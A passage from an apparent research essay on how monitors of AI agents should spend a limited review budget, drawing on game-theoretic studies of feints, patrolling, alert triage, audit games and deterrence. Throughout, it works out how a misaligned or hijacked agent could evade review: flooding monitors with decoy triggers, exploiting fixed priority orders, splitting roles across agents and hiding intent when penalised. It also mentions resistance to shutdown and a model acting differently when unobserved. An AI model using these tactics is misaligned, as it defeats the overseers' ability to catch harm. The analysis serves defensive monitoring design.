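In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the defender knows how often the attacker feints and interprets the signal accordingly. If the defender is risk-neutral, caring only about its average result, the attacker in the extreme case feints exactly half the time. The signal is then as likely to be false as true, so the defender learns nothing from it. The defender still has to send more force to the place indicated, because otherwise the attacker would stop feinting and send everything to the real target.

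So the defender has no false beliefs on average, but it loses 0.25 because the possibility of a feint makes the signal uninformative. If feints were impossible, the signal would always identify the target, the defender would match the attack, and the loss would be 0.

The same thing happens with reviews. Even if a monitor correctly estimates that 40 of its 50 triggers are decoys and that each trigger has a 1 in 50 chance of being the harmful one, it can review only five, so it misses the harmful action 90% of the time. The estimate helps only if the monitor can tell which triggers are decoys or can do more reviews.

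Decoys hurt a defender more if it doesn't expect them. In the model of military scouting in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), if a player expects decoys, they can at most reduce that player's odds of winning to even. The most vulnerable player is one who tries to exploit scouting reports without suspecting decoys. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) studies messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, when some players reason imperfectly. In many of his cases, rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves, and in the rest, rational players use mixed strategies that protect everyone from exploitation.

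This suggests that an operator should plan its reviews for the number of triggers an agent could produce, as well as the number it usually produces. An operator that sets its budget from the records of honest agents is like the unsuspecting player.

The Allied invasion of France in 1944 is the standard historical example, and *Feints* and Crawford's paper both refer to it. The Allies faked an army opposite Calais with inflatable tanks and false radio traffic, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German command believed that Normandy was the feint and kept 19 divisions at Calais after the landings. Because this belief was wrong, the Germans lost more than the model would predict for a defender with correct beliefs.

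### Can a better signal help the attacker?

The attacker's payoff in the model is 0.50 when the signal is almost useless, 0 at the dividing line between noisy and revealing signals, and 0.25 when the signal is almost perfect. Improving the signal from useless to moderately informative therefore helps the defender, but improving it further reverses part of that gain. Hendricks and McAfee prove that, among revealing signals, the attacker always prefers a more revealing one, because the attacker can then produce a false signal with a smaller diversion.

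By analogy, an adversary would find decoys easier to produce if the first check responded very predictably to certain actions. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exactly what triggers the check, but hardly a reason to use a worse one. The model in *Feints* leaves out much of what makes a better check useful. Its signal responds only to the amount of force, whereas a good first check can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones that look similar.

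Another difference is that an AI agent loses no force by feinting. Reading a password file as a decoy doesn't make a later database deletion any weaker. A standard result in game theory is that if misdirection has no downside for the attacker and one side's gain is the other's loss, a rational defender learns nothing from the attacker's messages. A monitor would then ignore differences among triggers that the agent can set off at will and choose among them at random. It should still watch those triggers as a group if harmful actions can't avoid setting them off.

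*Feints* also describes a version that takes place over time, in which a company launches an inferior product first, hoping its rival will use up resources copying it. The rival expects this and saves some resources in case the first product is a decoy. The company still benefits, because the rival's response is weaker even when the first product is genuine. Similarly, a monitor that saves reviews for later checks the early triggers less thoroughly, even when they are genuine.

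### One patroller and several attacks

An attacker can also use a real attack as a diversion. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, study a single patroller who moves between places on a map. Each target has a value and takes a given number of turns to attack. An alarm sounds if and only if someone attacks a target, and correctly identifies which one. The patroller stops an attack by arriving before it finishes. The attacker watches the patroller and can make k attacks, either all at once or one after another.

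An attacker can do better by striking targets in sequence than by striking them at the same time. In one example, two targets stand at opposite ends of a line, and an attack on either takes four turns. The patroller waits at one end and has just enough time to reach the other. If the attacker strikes both targets together, the patroller stops the attack beside it, then crosses and stops the other. If the attacker strikes the far target first, the patroller sets off towards it, and the attacker then strikes the target the patroller has left. The patroller can no longer save both, and no other starting position would have helped.

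A slightly slower response to an alarm can be better than the fastest one. In another example, the patroller can reach the first target in time by either a short route or a slightly longer one. If it takes the short route, a second attack is certain to succeed somewhere, but the longer route keeps both targets within reach. Similarly, a human investigator who spends 90 minutes on one agent's alarm can't respond to alarms from the others, so a response that can be interrupted may be better than a slightly faster one that can't.

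A computer can find the defender's best plan in time polynomial in the size of the map if the number of attacks is fixed in advance, but the problem is NP-hard if the number can vary, even when all the attacks come at once. For a monitor, the uncertainty about how many attacks will come is a more serious difficulty.

### Guessing the number of attacks wrongly

De Nittis and Gatti prove that a patroller can lose much by misjudging the number of attacks in either direction. A patroller that expects too few answers a diversion and leaves the valuable targets unprotected. If it expects too many, it stays where it is, waiting for a major attack that never comes, and loses targets it could have saved. On the least favourable maps, misjudging the number by one can reduce the value it saves from nearly everything to nearly nothing.

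They also measure the loss as a difference instead of a ratio. If each target is worth at most 1, a defender who underestimates the number of attacks by three can lose almost 3. Overestimating by three can lead to the same loss, though the loss from overestimating can't exceed the number of attacks that actually occur.

This seems to contradict the inspection game, where planning for too many periods did much less harm than planning for too few. But the inspector in that example still made some inspections in the early periods, while a patroller who expects too many attacks may not respond to the early ones at all. The patrolling results are also for the worst possible maps, while the inspection figures came from one example. For an AI monitor, the results suggest that saving some reviews for later is safer than saving all of them.

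A defender could react to each attack as it comes instead of guessing how many there will be. De Nittis and Gatti show that no such rule without randomness can guarantee more than 1/(k − 1) of the value saved by a defender who knew the number of attacks, k. The difficult case has one remote target and a cluster of others. When the alarm sounds at the remote target, the defender should go if this is the only attack and stay if more are coming, but it can't tell which. If there are ten attacks, answering the first can mean saving one target instead of nine.

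Randomising helps here too. If the patroller answers each alarm with probability ½ and otherwise stays where it is, with ten attacks it saves about 22% of what a fully informed defender would save, compared with 11% for the best fixed rule. The improvement almost disappears by 100 attacks. De Nittis and Gatti calculate this improvement for one family of difficult maps, so it is not proven for every map.

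The patroller knows that every alarm signals a real attack, so each diversion uses up one of the attacker's k attacks and does damage if ignored. An AI agent can create decoys without using up any of its harmful actions, and the defender loses nothing by ignoring them if it can recognise them. De Nittis and Gatti leave false alarms to future work, noting that a defender facing them would have to decide whether an alarm is worth answering at all.

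## What have experiments on overloaded alert review found?

Security teams must choose which alerts to investigate because their monitoring software raises far more than they can handle. (An alert corresponds to a trigger, and an investigation to a review.) When attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, the software raised alerts, but staff missed them among all the others. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues give that example in *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings* and also describe U.S. Air Force networks, which produce millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of these, but thousands remain. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where employees open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day and set off more than 30,000 alerts.

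Researchers have used settings like these to test rules for choosing which alerts to investigate when investigations are limited and the attacker knows the rule. Most of the experiments are simulations, some built on real alert data. Aron Laszka and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik worked on three of the four main studies, so the results are less independent than they might look.

### Why a fixed priority order is easy to exploit

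A team with too many alerts will naturally review the most serious ones first. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when the attacker knows the order.

In one model, software sorts alerts into types. Each attack sets off each type with a known probability, and ordinary activity adds a random number of false alarms. The defender puts the types in order and investigates every alert of one type before moving to the next, until the budget runs out. It catches the attack if it reaches any alert that the attack set off. Attackers can often work out the order, because they can estimate the same losses and costs that the defender used to set it. They then choose an attack whose alerts come so late in the order that the defender never reaches them.

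If there are two types of alert and the budget is just enough to clear one, the defender faces the same choice as in the earlier example with one guard and targets A and B. With the same payoffs, always starting with the serious type lets the attacker gain 6, while the best random order limits the average gain to 3.75.

Laszka and colleagues therefore have the defender draw the order at random, with probabilities chosen to limit the attacker's gain. They also suggest investigating the alerts within each type in random order, so that an attacker can't time its attack to make its alert come last.

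### How hard is it to find the best rule?

Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard. In the proof, the budget covers k types of alert, and the defender can catch every attack only by finding k types that together include at least one alert from each attack. This is the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. A computer can quickly calculate the chance of catching an attack for any single order, but there are too many orders to check easily, with about 3.6 million for just ten types.

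Schlenker and colleagues studied how to assign alerts to analysts who differ in speed and in how well they recognise each kind of attack. In their model, the attacker knows the probability of each assignment and chooses a system to attack and a method. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard even with one analyst, because some alerts take longer than others. An analyst who needs 0.4 of a shift for each alert has time for 2.5 alerts per shift but can finish only two, so no real schedule can achieve the coverage in a plan based on 2.5. If each analyst takes the same time over every type of alert, a computer can solve the problem quickly.

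The shortcut first solves the problem with fractions allowed, then searches only the real schedules close to that solution. With 20 systems and up to five analysts, its results were within 1% of those from a full search. It took less than a second on average and was up to 100 times faster than the full search. With 100 systems and up to 14 analysts, it still finished in under a minute.

Yan and colleagues also let the defender cap how much of the budget each type of alert can use, so that a flood of one type can't use up all the investigations. Finding the best caps is NP-hard even if the order is fixed. To check their approximate method, they tested it on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with five employees, eight files and four types of alert. The method came within about 1% of the best possible result after trying about 2.5% of the possible caps.

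So the computation probably isn't a serious obstacle for an AI monitor that sorts triggers into a handful of types.

### How much do better rules help?

Schlenker and colleagues compared their method with two simpler rules on 30 randomly generated games, in which the defender lost between 1 and 10 from an undetected attack. With 20 systems, ten analysts and four types of alert, the defender lost 7.52 on average with their method. It lost 9.09 if analysts started with the most serious alerts from the most important systems, and 9.65 if they received alerts at random. Random assignment did worst, so randomness helps only if the defender sets the probabilities well. Even with the best method, the average loss was large, since the maximum was 10.

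Yan and colleagues used records from 28 working days at the Vanderbilt hospital. An employee could set off an alert by opening the record of a colleague, a neighbour or someone with the same surname. The seven types of alert together produced about 420 alerts a day. They sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, and let each employee choose one patient's record to misuse, or none. They compared their rule with a random order, random caps, and a fixed order that put the violations with the largest gain first.

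Their rule did best at every budget from 10 to 100 audits. The fixed order did very poorly because employees could predict it. Random caps did better than the other two alternatives, partly because the auditor could still choose the best order for whatever caps it drew. With 90 audits or more, their rule reduced the loss to zero, since no employee could expect to gain from misuse. The pattern was much the same with 1,000 credit applications and budgets of up to 250 audits.

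The result of zero loss needs some caution, because complete deterrence probably depended on which types of alert the 50 sampled employees could set off. In the hospital test, an employee's payoff was between 10 and 27 for a successful violation and −15 for getting caught, minus 1 for any attempt. With these payoffs, an employee gives up only if the chance of an audit is at least 36% for the least valuable violation and 62% for the most valuable. Spreading 90 audits evenly over 420 alerts would give each alert only a 21% chance, too low to deter even the least valuable violation. Yan and colleagues say they chose the payoffs ad hoc and don't know how sensitive the comparison is to such choices.

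### An attacker that learns

The first three studies treat the attack as a single event. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) modeled a game that lasts many periods and gave both sides a budget. In each period, ordinary activity produces false alarms, and the attacker sees them before choosing which attacks to launch. Each attack uses part of the attacker's budget. The defender then chooses which alerts to investigate, without knowing which came from attacks. The attacker knows the defender's rule for choosing alerts and its past investigations, but not what it will investigate in the current period.

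Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find good strategies for the attacker and the defender. They started with simple strategies and calculated the best mixture for each side. They then trained a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new defender against the attacker's, added the two new strategies to the existing ones, and recalculated the mixtures. They repeated this until neither side could improve noticeably, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

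One test used recorded traffic from a small office network, including seven kinds of attack. Suricata, a widely used detection program, scanned the traffic for suspicious patterns. Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alarms by 100 to represent a larger network, producing about 92,000 false alarms every half hour. The defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500 alerts in that time, or at most 1.6% of them. The trained rule cut the defender's loss by about half compared with dividing the investigations evenly among the types of alert. Dividing them evenly did much better than following Suricata's own priorities.

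The other test used about 285,000 credit card transactions, fewer than 500 of them fraudulent. Every half hour, there were about 96 false alarms and between 10 and 30 investigations. The trained rule's loss was typically at least 25% lower than the alternatives', which included the rules from Laszka's and Yan's earlier studies. Those two rules sometimes did worse than dividing the investigations evenly. Both fix priorities before the number of alerts is known and treat each period separately, whereas the attacker adapts.

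Yan's rule did better than the trained rule against a cruder attacker that launched the most damaging attacks within its budget, by 8% with a small defence budget and 13% with a large one. Planning for a clever adversary therefore gives modestly worse results if the actual adversary is careless. But a more careful attacker could make Yan's rule do nearly 18% worse.

Misjudging the attacker's budget raised the defender's loss only slightly. In the network test, the loss was about 5% higher when the defender assumed an attack budget of 120 and the true budget was 60 or 180. In the fraud test, the increase stayed below 10%. These effects are much milder than the worst cases in the patrolling model, but they come from only two datasets.

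In *SAC-AP*, Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022) kept the same game but used a learning method that also rewards a strategy for staying random. In both tests, the defender's loss fell by about another 21% at the smallest defence budget, but only by 5% to 7% at the largest. The biggest improvement, 30%, came when the defender believed the attacker's budget was twice its true size. However, they also trained the attackers with the new method, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker attackers unless every rule faced the same ones.

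The same doubt applies to any test against a trained attacker. The test can reveal a weakness in the rule, but if the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed.

### Quiet attacks and deliberate noise

In all four studies, the attacker mainly chooses which alerts to set off and cannot take a harmless action just to waste an investigation. Laszka et al., Yan et al. and Tong et al. assume that false alarms follow a known pattern of ordinary activity, and Schlenker et al. assume that both sides know the number of alerts in advance.

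Yan and colleagues put the probability that an attacker would distort that pattern at almost zero, because the attacker would lose far more by doing so than they would gain from a few undetected violations. That seems reasonable for a hospital employee, who would have to open many records without a good reason, each of which might look like a violation. It is much less reasonable for an AI agent, which can take dozens of extra actions with almost no effort.

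The study by Tong and colleagues comes closest to covering deliberate noise, because the attacker can launch several attacks in one period. The attacker could use a noisy attack to bury the alerts from a quiet one, though the noisy attack would use up part of the attacker's budget. The experiments were not designed to test this tactic.

In their model, an attack that sets off more alerts is usually easier to catch, because investigating any one of them exposes it. The table applies their formula to three of the attacks in the network test, assuming the defender investigates 30 random alerts of the type the attack sets off. The last column extends the model by having the attacker double the number of false alarms with harmless decoys that never expose the attacker.

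| Attack | Alerts it sets off | Ordinary false alarms of that type | Chance of catching it | Chance after decoys double the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 1,230 | 7,200 | 99% | 91% |
| Overloading a server | 24 | 4,000 | 16% | 9% |
| Attacking a website | 6 | 1,600 | 11% | 5% |

An attacker should choose a quiet attack and, if possible, add decoys too. For the two quieter attacks, doubling the false alarms roughly halves the chance of detection. The defender would need about twice as many investigations of that type to restore it.

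The finding about fixed orders probably applies to decoys too, and may even understate the problem. If a monitor always reviews database commands first, an agent can use up the budget with harmless database commands and then do harm with another type of action. A cap on reviews of each type would protect the reviews meant for other types, but it wouldn't help if the harmful action was also a database command. The measured improvements of 25% or 50% do not carry over in the same way, because the rules were trained on ordinary false alarms and an agent that adds decoys changes the pattern of false alarms.

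These experiments also can't show how an attacker might drain a budget gradually, because the defender gets a new budget in every period. Tong and colleagues say that old alerts can still be investigated later, but their formula for the next period includes only new alerts, and an attack succeeds if the defender doesn't investigate it in the same period. So in practice the model has no growing backlog that could force the defender to choose between old alerts and new ones.

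### Wearing down the person who approves

Repeated requests can defeat a human check, as happened in a breach at Uber in September 2022. According to Uber, an attacker who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The requests blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

Approving any of these requests would have let the attacker in, so they were not decoys. The attacker only had to keep asking until the contractor made one mistake, rather than use up a fixed number of reviews. If a person wrongly approves 5% of such requests and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 requests succeeds is 64%. Stopping everything after three denials in a row, as Claude Code does, would reduce this to 14%. It would do nothing against decoys, because a reviewer correctly approves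 those.

We can't know from one breach how often this tactic works. The contractor may have been tired, confused or careless, and failed attempts rarely make the news. But the case confirms that real attackers use repetition against human approvers. The four studies leave this tactic out because the analysts in them never tire.

### What has anyone measured on AI agents?

There is much less direct evidence about AI agents. Researchers have measured the false-alarm rates of AI monitors, and Anthropic's experiment measured how people's attention declines as an agent asks for more approvals. The agent did not raise alarms on purpose in either case. Turan's simulation included deliberate filler but no real agent or reviewer.

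Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, tested a related use of a monitoring budget in systems where several AI agents work together. When such a system fails, engineers want to know which step caused the failure without examining every step. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how errors spread from one step to the next, then used it to choose the steps whose outputs best distinguish the possible causes.

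In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. Even with full observation, though, the method found the exact faulty step only about 39% of the time. In a second test, on agents that call software tools, broader coverage gave better results. In a third, hiding the outputs of either of two agents made the diagnosis more accurate, so extra monitoring can obscure the cause.

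The failures in these tests were errors rather than sabotage, and they were diagnosed after the task had ended. The method also doesn't randomise its observation points. An adversary that knew which 10% of the stages the monitor would observe could do harm in the other 90%, just as an attacker can exploit a fixed priority order.

Zhang and colleagues note that no dedicated benchmark tests how to place a limited number of monitors in a multi-agent system. Existing benchmarks measure how well a given monitoring arrangement works but don't identify the best arrangement under a budget.

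None of these studies had an AI agent set off triggers on purpose to use up reviews, though a lesser-known experiment may have. Until such an experiment is available, there is no measured value for d, the chance that reviewing a decoy exposes the agent. The earlier calculations show that d can determine whether decoys help the agent at all. The studies also don't show how many decoys an agent could add to a real job before they interfered with its work.

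## Can penalties, warnings and adaptive rules make a small budget go further?

So far, reviews have protected the defender mainly by catching harm, but they can also deter it. If a violator loses enough when caught, a small chance of review may stop it from trying, and a few reviews could then protect a long turn.

### How large must the chance of review be?

Suppose a violator gains g if the monitor misses its harmful action, loses x if a review catches it, and gets 0 if it behaves. If the chance of review is q, the harmful action is worth (1 − q)g − qx on average. This is zero or less when q is at least g/(g + x), the deterrence threshold. The threshold is one half if x equals g, and one tenth if x is nine times g.

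| Loss if caught | Deterrence threshold | Most triggers for which five reviews are enough |
|---|---|---|
| g | 50% | 10 |
| 4g | 20% | 25 |
| 9g | 10% | 50 |
| 19g | 5% | 100 |

In the running example, with ten triggers and five reviews, a penalty equal to the gain is just enough to deter the agent, and one decoy is enough to end that deterrence. With a penalty of nine times the gain, the agent needs 41 decoys. With a penalty of 19 times the gain, the defender could ignore triggers and review 5 of the 100 actions at random, which would also deter harmful actions that set off no trigger.

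All this assumes that a review always recognises harm. If it does so only 80% of the time, a threshold of 10% becomes 12.5%.

### Choosing the punishment as well as the audits

The economist Gary Becker described crime as this kind of calculation in 1968 and asked how society should balance the costs of crime, detection and punishment. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) turned Becker's question into a security game. An auditor who can check one of n targets chooses the probability p of checking each target and a punishment x. The attacker knows these choices and picks a target. The attacker's average payoff is the same as in an ordinary security game, minus px. The auditor loses ax whether or not it catches anyone, where a is the loss per unit of punishment. In a hospital, for instance, harsh fines may make staff fearful and less productive.

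In the earlier example with one guard, targets A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker. Suppose the attacker can now also choose not to attack, and each unit of punishment lowers the defender's payoff by 0.3. The table gives the defender's best result at several levels of punishment, assuming the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

| Punishment | Attacker's choice | Average damage | Cost of the punishment | Total |
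|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A or B | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 3.6 | B | 3.52 | 1.08 | 4.60 |
| 3.66 | C | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 |
| 10 | C | 1.70 | 3.00 | 4.70 |
| 10.7 | No attack | 0 | 3.21 | 3.21 |

A punishment of 3.6 is worse than none, because the defender bears its cost and the attacker still strikes B. At 3.66 the attacker switches to C, and at 10.7 it stops attacking. If each unit of punishment cost 0.2, full deterrence would be the best plan, but if it cost 0.5, the defender should not punish at all.

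The total rises and falls more than once as the punishment increases, so the defender can't find the best level by testing a middle value and moving towards the better side. The problem is not a linear program, because the attacker's payoff contains the product of two values the defender chooses, p and x. It is also non-convex, which means that a plan halfway between two permitted plans may not be permitted, and standard methods can stop at a plan that isn't the best. Fixing x makes the problem a linear program, so the defender could solve it at evenly spaced values of x. But when punishment is very costly, a small change in x changes the total a lot, so this could take too many steps.

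As in an ordinary security game, Blocki and colleagues solve one problem for each target the attacker might pick. Apart from some simple cases that they solve separately, they prove that in the best plan every other target either gets no audits or is as attractive to the attacker as the one picked. The audited targets are those with the highest payoffs for the attacker when unaudited, so the algorithm only has to try each possible cut-off in that ranking. For a given cut-off, x determines all the probabilities, so x is the only unknown. The best x is either at the edge of its permitted range or where the slope of the auditor's payoff is zero, and the algorithm finds these points by solving polynomial equations. It can get as close to the best result as the auditor wants, in time polynomial in the number of targets.

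*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* extends the method to several auditors who can each check only certain targets, such as managers who audit their own staff. For any group of auditors, the audit probabilities of the targets that only they can check can add up to at most the number of auditors in the group. For example, if only one specialist can check four database commands, their average chance of review is at most 25%, however many code reviewers the operator hires. A 25% chance is enough to deter an attack only if the penalty is at least three times the gain.

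The number of these limits can be exponential, but it is small if the auditors work in separate teams or the targets fall into a few types. In a test with 200 targets and 100 auditors, using the limits directly cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81. The extension also lets the auditor set a different punishment for each target. The best plan sets no punishment for the target the attacker ends up choosing, since punishing it would cost money and might push the attacker towards something worse.

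### What does an AI agent lose when a review catches it?

Just as a hospital can fine or dismiss an employee, an operator can withdraw a misaligned agent from use, remove its permissions or retrain it to change its goals. Whether the agent would count any of these as a loss depends on what it wants. The threat of shutdown would not deter an agent that is indifferent to being shut down, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that researchers still need to clarify why, and how strongly, agents would resist shutdown. Removing permissions is useful even if the agent does not count it as a loss, because it limits what the agent can do next.

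If the outsider behind a hijacked agent loses nothing when an attempt is caught, the deterrence threshold is 100% and only blocking the action helps. If the monitor reviews half of the harmful actions and the outsider makes five independent attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets through. Retraining the agent may make it harder to hijack, but it doesn't punish the outsider.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the training update as the penalty. In its model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to check. If the auditor catches a bad answer, training makes similar answers less likely. The solver doesn't have to anticipate or fear the penalty, because an "incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more probable.

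In the model's mixed equilibrium, the auditor's check rate equals the deterrence threshold. But the auditor also learns from rewards, which weakens the effect of a heavier penalty on the solver. If the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each check and loses nothing for a false alarm, the formula gives 90% good answers at equilibrium whatever the solver's penalty, and a heavier penalty only makes the auditor check less. A defender that commits to a review rate avoids this because it keeps reviewing even when it finds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust both sets of rewards during training. With a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%, though hallucinations differ from deliberate sabotage.

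### Should a defender rely on deterrence?

Deterrence can make a few reviews as useful as many, and it can prevent harm even if the reviews happen after the action. It may also suit AI agents in some ways. An operator can state the review rate and the penalty in the agent's instructions. The penalty can also be much larger than any that an employer could impose on one employee, because the operator can retrain every copy after catching one.

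However, deterrence requires the violator to expect the penalty. According to *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, deterrence depends on the likelihood of capture and the severity and speed of punishment, and offenders must at least believe that the authorities will catch and punish them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to misbehaviour by AI, finds no sign in the incidents it examines that agents anticipated penalties. At least one model was more candid when told that nobody was observing it, so beliefs about monitoring can affect behaviour, but this does not show that the model weighed a penalty.

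Penalties can also lead a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping. In an experiment that *Deviant Machines* cites, models trained with penalties for "bad thoughts" hid their intent and continued to misbehave. Criminologists call a similar response in people restrictive deterrence, where offenders change how they offend but don't stop. Penalties could therefore replace misbehaviour that a monitor would notice with misbehaviour that sets off no trigger.

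Withdrawal may also be a weaker penalty than it seems. Suppose an agent wants to do harm worth g as often as it can, has a 10% chance of review each time, and loses only its later chances if caught. With one chance left, it acts and gains 0.9g on average. With two left, waiting for the last one is worth 0.9g, but acting both times is worth 0.9 × (g + 0.9g) = 1.71g. Acting every time is best for any number of equal chances, so the threat of withdrawal never deters this agent when its chances are equal. But if the last of two chances is worth 20g, waiting for it is worth 18g and acting both times is worth only 0.9 × (g + 18g) = 17.1g, so the agent skips the small harm and waits to do the large one.

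Penalties may also fail to deter an agent that has little to lose. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* models people near a desperation threshold, a level of resources below which it is extremely harmful to fall. They may exploit others even when the punishment is severe enough that they lose on average, because failure leaves them scarcely worse off. By analogy, the threat of withdrawal may not deter a misaligned agent that expects a newer model to replace it next week.

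The defender should therefore choose the number of reviews as if penalties deterred nobody. Suppose it relies on a penalty of nine times the agent's gain and reviews one of ten triggers instead of five. If the penalty doesn't deter the agent, the harmful action escapes review 90% of the time instead of 50%.

### Warning some users that an audit may follow

A defender can also tell people when they are at risk of an audit. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, designed such a scheme for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the hospital in the earlier study of alert priorities. It works as follows:

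1. An employee asks to open a patient's record, and the request sets off an alert, for example because the two share a surname.
2. The software estimates how many alerts are still to come that day, divides the remaining audits among the types of alert, and calculates this alert's chance of an audit.
3. It then decides at random whether to warn the employee that the access may lead to an investigation.
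4. An employee who sees the warning can quit or proceed. Without a warning, the record opens immediately.
5. The software deducts the expected cost of an audit from the budget, using one audit rate for requests with a warning and another for those without.
6. At the end of the day, the auditor draws the accesses to check at those rates.

The software chooses the rates so that a rational attacker who sees a warning will quit. For alerts about a shared surname, the attacker in the study gains 400 from an undetected violation and loses 2,000 from a detected one, so the deterrence threshold is an audit probability of one-sixth. Suppose the auditor can check only 10% of these alerts. Without warnings, an attack is worth 160 on average, so the attacker goes ahead. With warnings, the software can warn 60% of requests and audit one-sixth of those, which is still 10% of the total. The attacker quits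 if warned and otherwise succeeds, because requests without a warning are never audited.

The attacker's average gain is still 160, but the auditor's average loss falls from 350 to 160 because all the audits are used to make the warnings credible. Yan and colleagues prove that the best scheme of this kind never leaves the auditor worse off than in the same game without warnings.

Warnings also deter honest staff. In the hospital's records, employees abandoned their requests after 18.6% of warnings, so warning on 60% of requests would lead staff to abandon about 11% of legitimate ones. The model includes this loss and turns the warnings off if it is too high.

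The test used 10.75 million accesses from 56 working days, with about 460 alerts a day. The scheme reduced the auditor's expected loss by 16% with 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70, compared with the same game without warnings. These figures assume that the auditor loses very little when a warning scares off an honest employee. When that loss was ten times as large and more of the budget was held back for repeated requests, the reduction with 30 audits was only 3%. All the results are calculated for a perfectly rational attacker, with payoffs based on an expert's advice, so they don't show how many real violations the warnings would stop.

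Since a request without a warning may carry no risk, an attacker could quit after every warning and try again until a request brings no warning. In the example, this would take 2.5 requests on average. Yan and colleagues answer that quitting effectively reveals who the attacker is. The auditor can't punish an abandoned request, but if the same person later opens a record, an investigation will find the evidence. Their scheme holds back 1% or 5% of the budget to investigate repeated requests. If someone quits and returns on another day, the auditor applies the higher audit rate for warned requests.

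This answer is only partly convincing. Honest employees often quit too, so a single abandoned request is weak evidence, and 1% of 50 audits a day is only half an audit. The answer also works only if the auditor can recognise the same person each time. If several copies of an AI agent each try once, no copy repeats a request, and the operator would have to link their sessions to notice the pattern.

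An attacker could also wait until the end of the day, when the software has used most of its budget and past records suggest that few alerts are still to come. To prevent this, the software stops lowering its estimate of future alerts once the estimate gets very small, so it uses the remaining audits more slowly.

Nobody appears to have tried the scheme on AI agents. It might deter a misaligned agent that tries to avoid detection, but it wouldn't deter an outsider with nothing to lose. Warnings might also cause honest agents to abandon useful work.

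### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

When an auditor faces many people at once, the right number of audits depends on what all of them do. The "agents" in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) are people, such as benefit applicants, who report their own circumstances to claim a payment. The auditor commits to an audit rate for each kind of claim. If there are several equilibria, Das, Yu and Zhang assume the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

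In one of their examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone caught overclaiming pays a penalty of 4. An applicant who qualifies for 1 but claims 2 gets 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit rate, so lying is worth more than honesty if p is below 25%. At exactly 25%, the two are worth the same to these applicants. The auditor's result is then 0.25 per applicant if they all lie and about 1.88 if they are all honest. As in a security game, the auditor can break the tie by auditing at a slightly higher rate, which makes honesty the only equilibrium and still gives almost 1.88. It would be sensible to add the same small margin to any review rate based on g/(g + x).

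A fixed budget makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 claim the higher payment and the auditor can check 40% of them, so nobody gains by lying. But if all 1,000 claim the higher payment, the audit rate falls to 20% and lying becomes worthwhile. Both situations are stable. Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer, everyone claiming the higher payment is an equilibrium under every rule the auditor could choose. With more than 250, the auditor can rule it out. Half as many audits, 125, are just enough to sustain honesty if everyone is already honest.

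Das and colleagues prove that when each audit has a price and there is no fixed budget, the auditor gains nothing by changing its audit rates after seeing the claims, provided two conditions hold. First, the penalty doesn't grow proportionally faster than the payment, so doubling the payment at most doubles the penalty. Second, each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern of claims. An applicant then responds only to the final audit rates, so fixed rates can produce any equilibrium that an adaptive rule can. With a fixed budget, they study only adaptive rules, because an auditor that plans in advance may schedule more audits of one kind of claim than there turn out to be claims of that kind.

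The second condition doesn't hold when a monitor watches a single AI agent. The agent may produce most of the triggers during its turn, and it can add decoys to change the pattern that an adaptive rule responds to. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether such a monitor should adapt.

### Can a defender avoid being swamped?

*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) describes two similar stable situations in law enforcement, one with widespread compliance and one with overstretched enforcement. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) proposes concentrating enforcement on a few people at a time, preferably after a warning. In the paper's simulations, this moved a group from the bad situation to the good one with less punishment than random enforcement did.

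A blog post about their work, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), gives an example. Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, but the authority can punish only one person per round. If both violate the rule, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate it. If the authority announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies, which leaves the punishment available for Bob, so Bob complies too. Nobody pays a penalty, and the authority needs no extra capacity.

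Lemos and Stein suggest a variant in *Strategic Enforcement* in which the authority concentrates on the worst violators at any given time. A monitor could similarly give more reviews to the agents that set off the most triggers, which would make decoys less attractive. But an outsider who had hijacked two agents could use one to set off many triggers and the other to do the harm.

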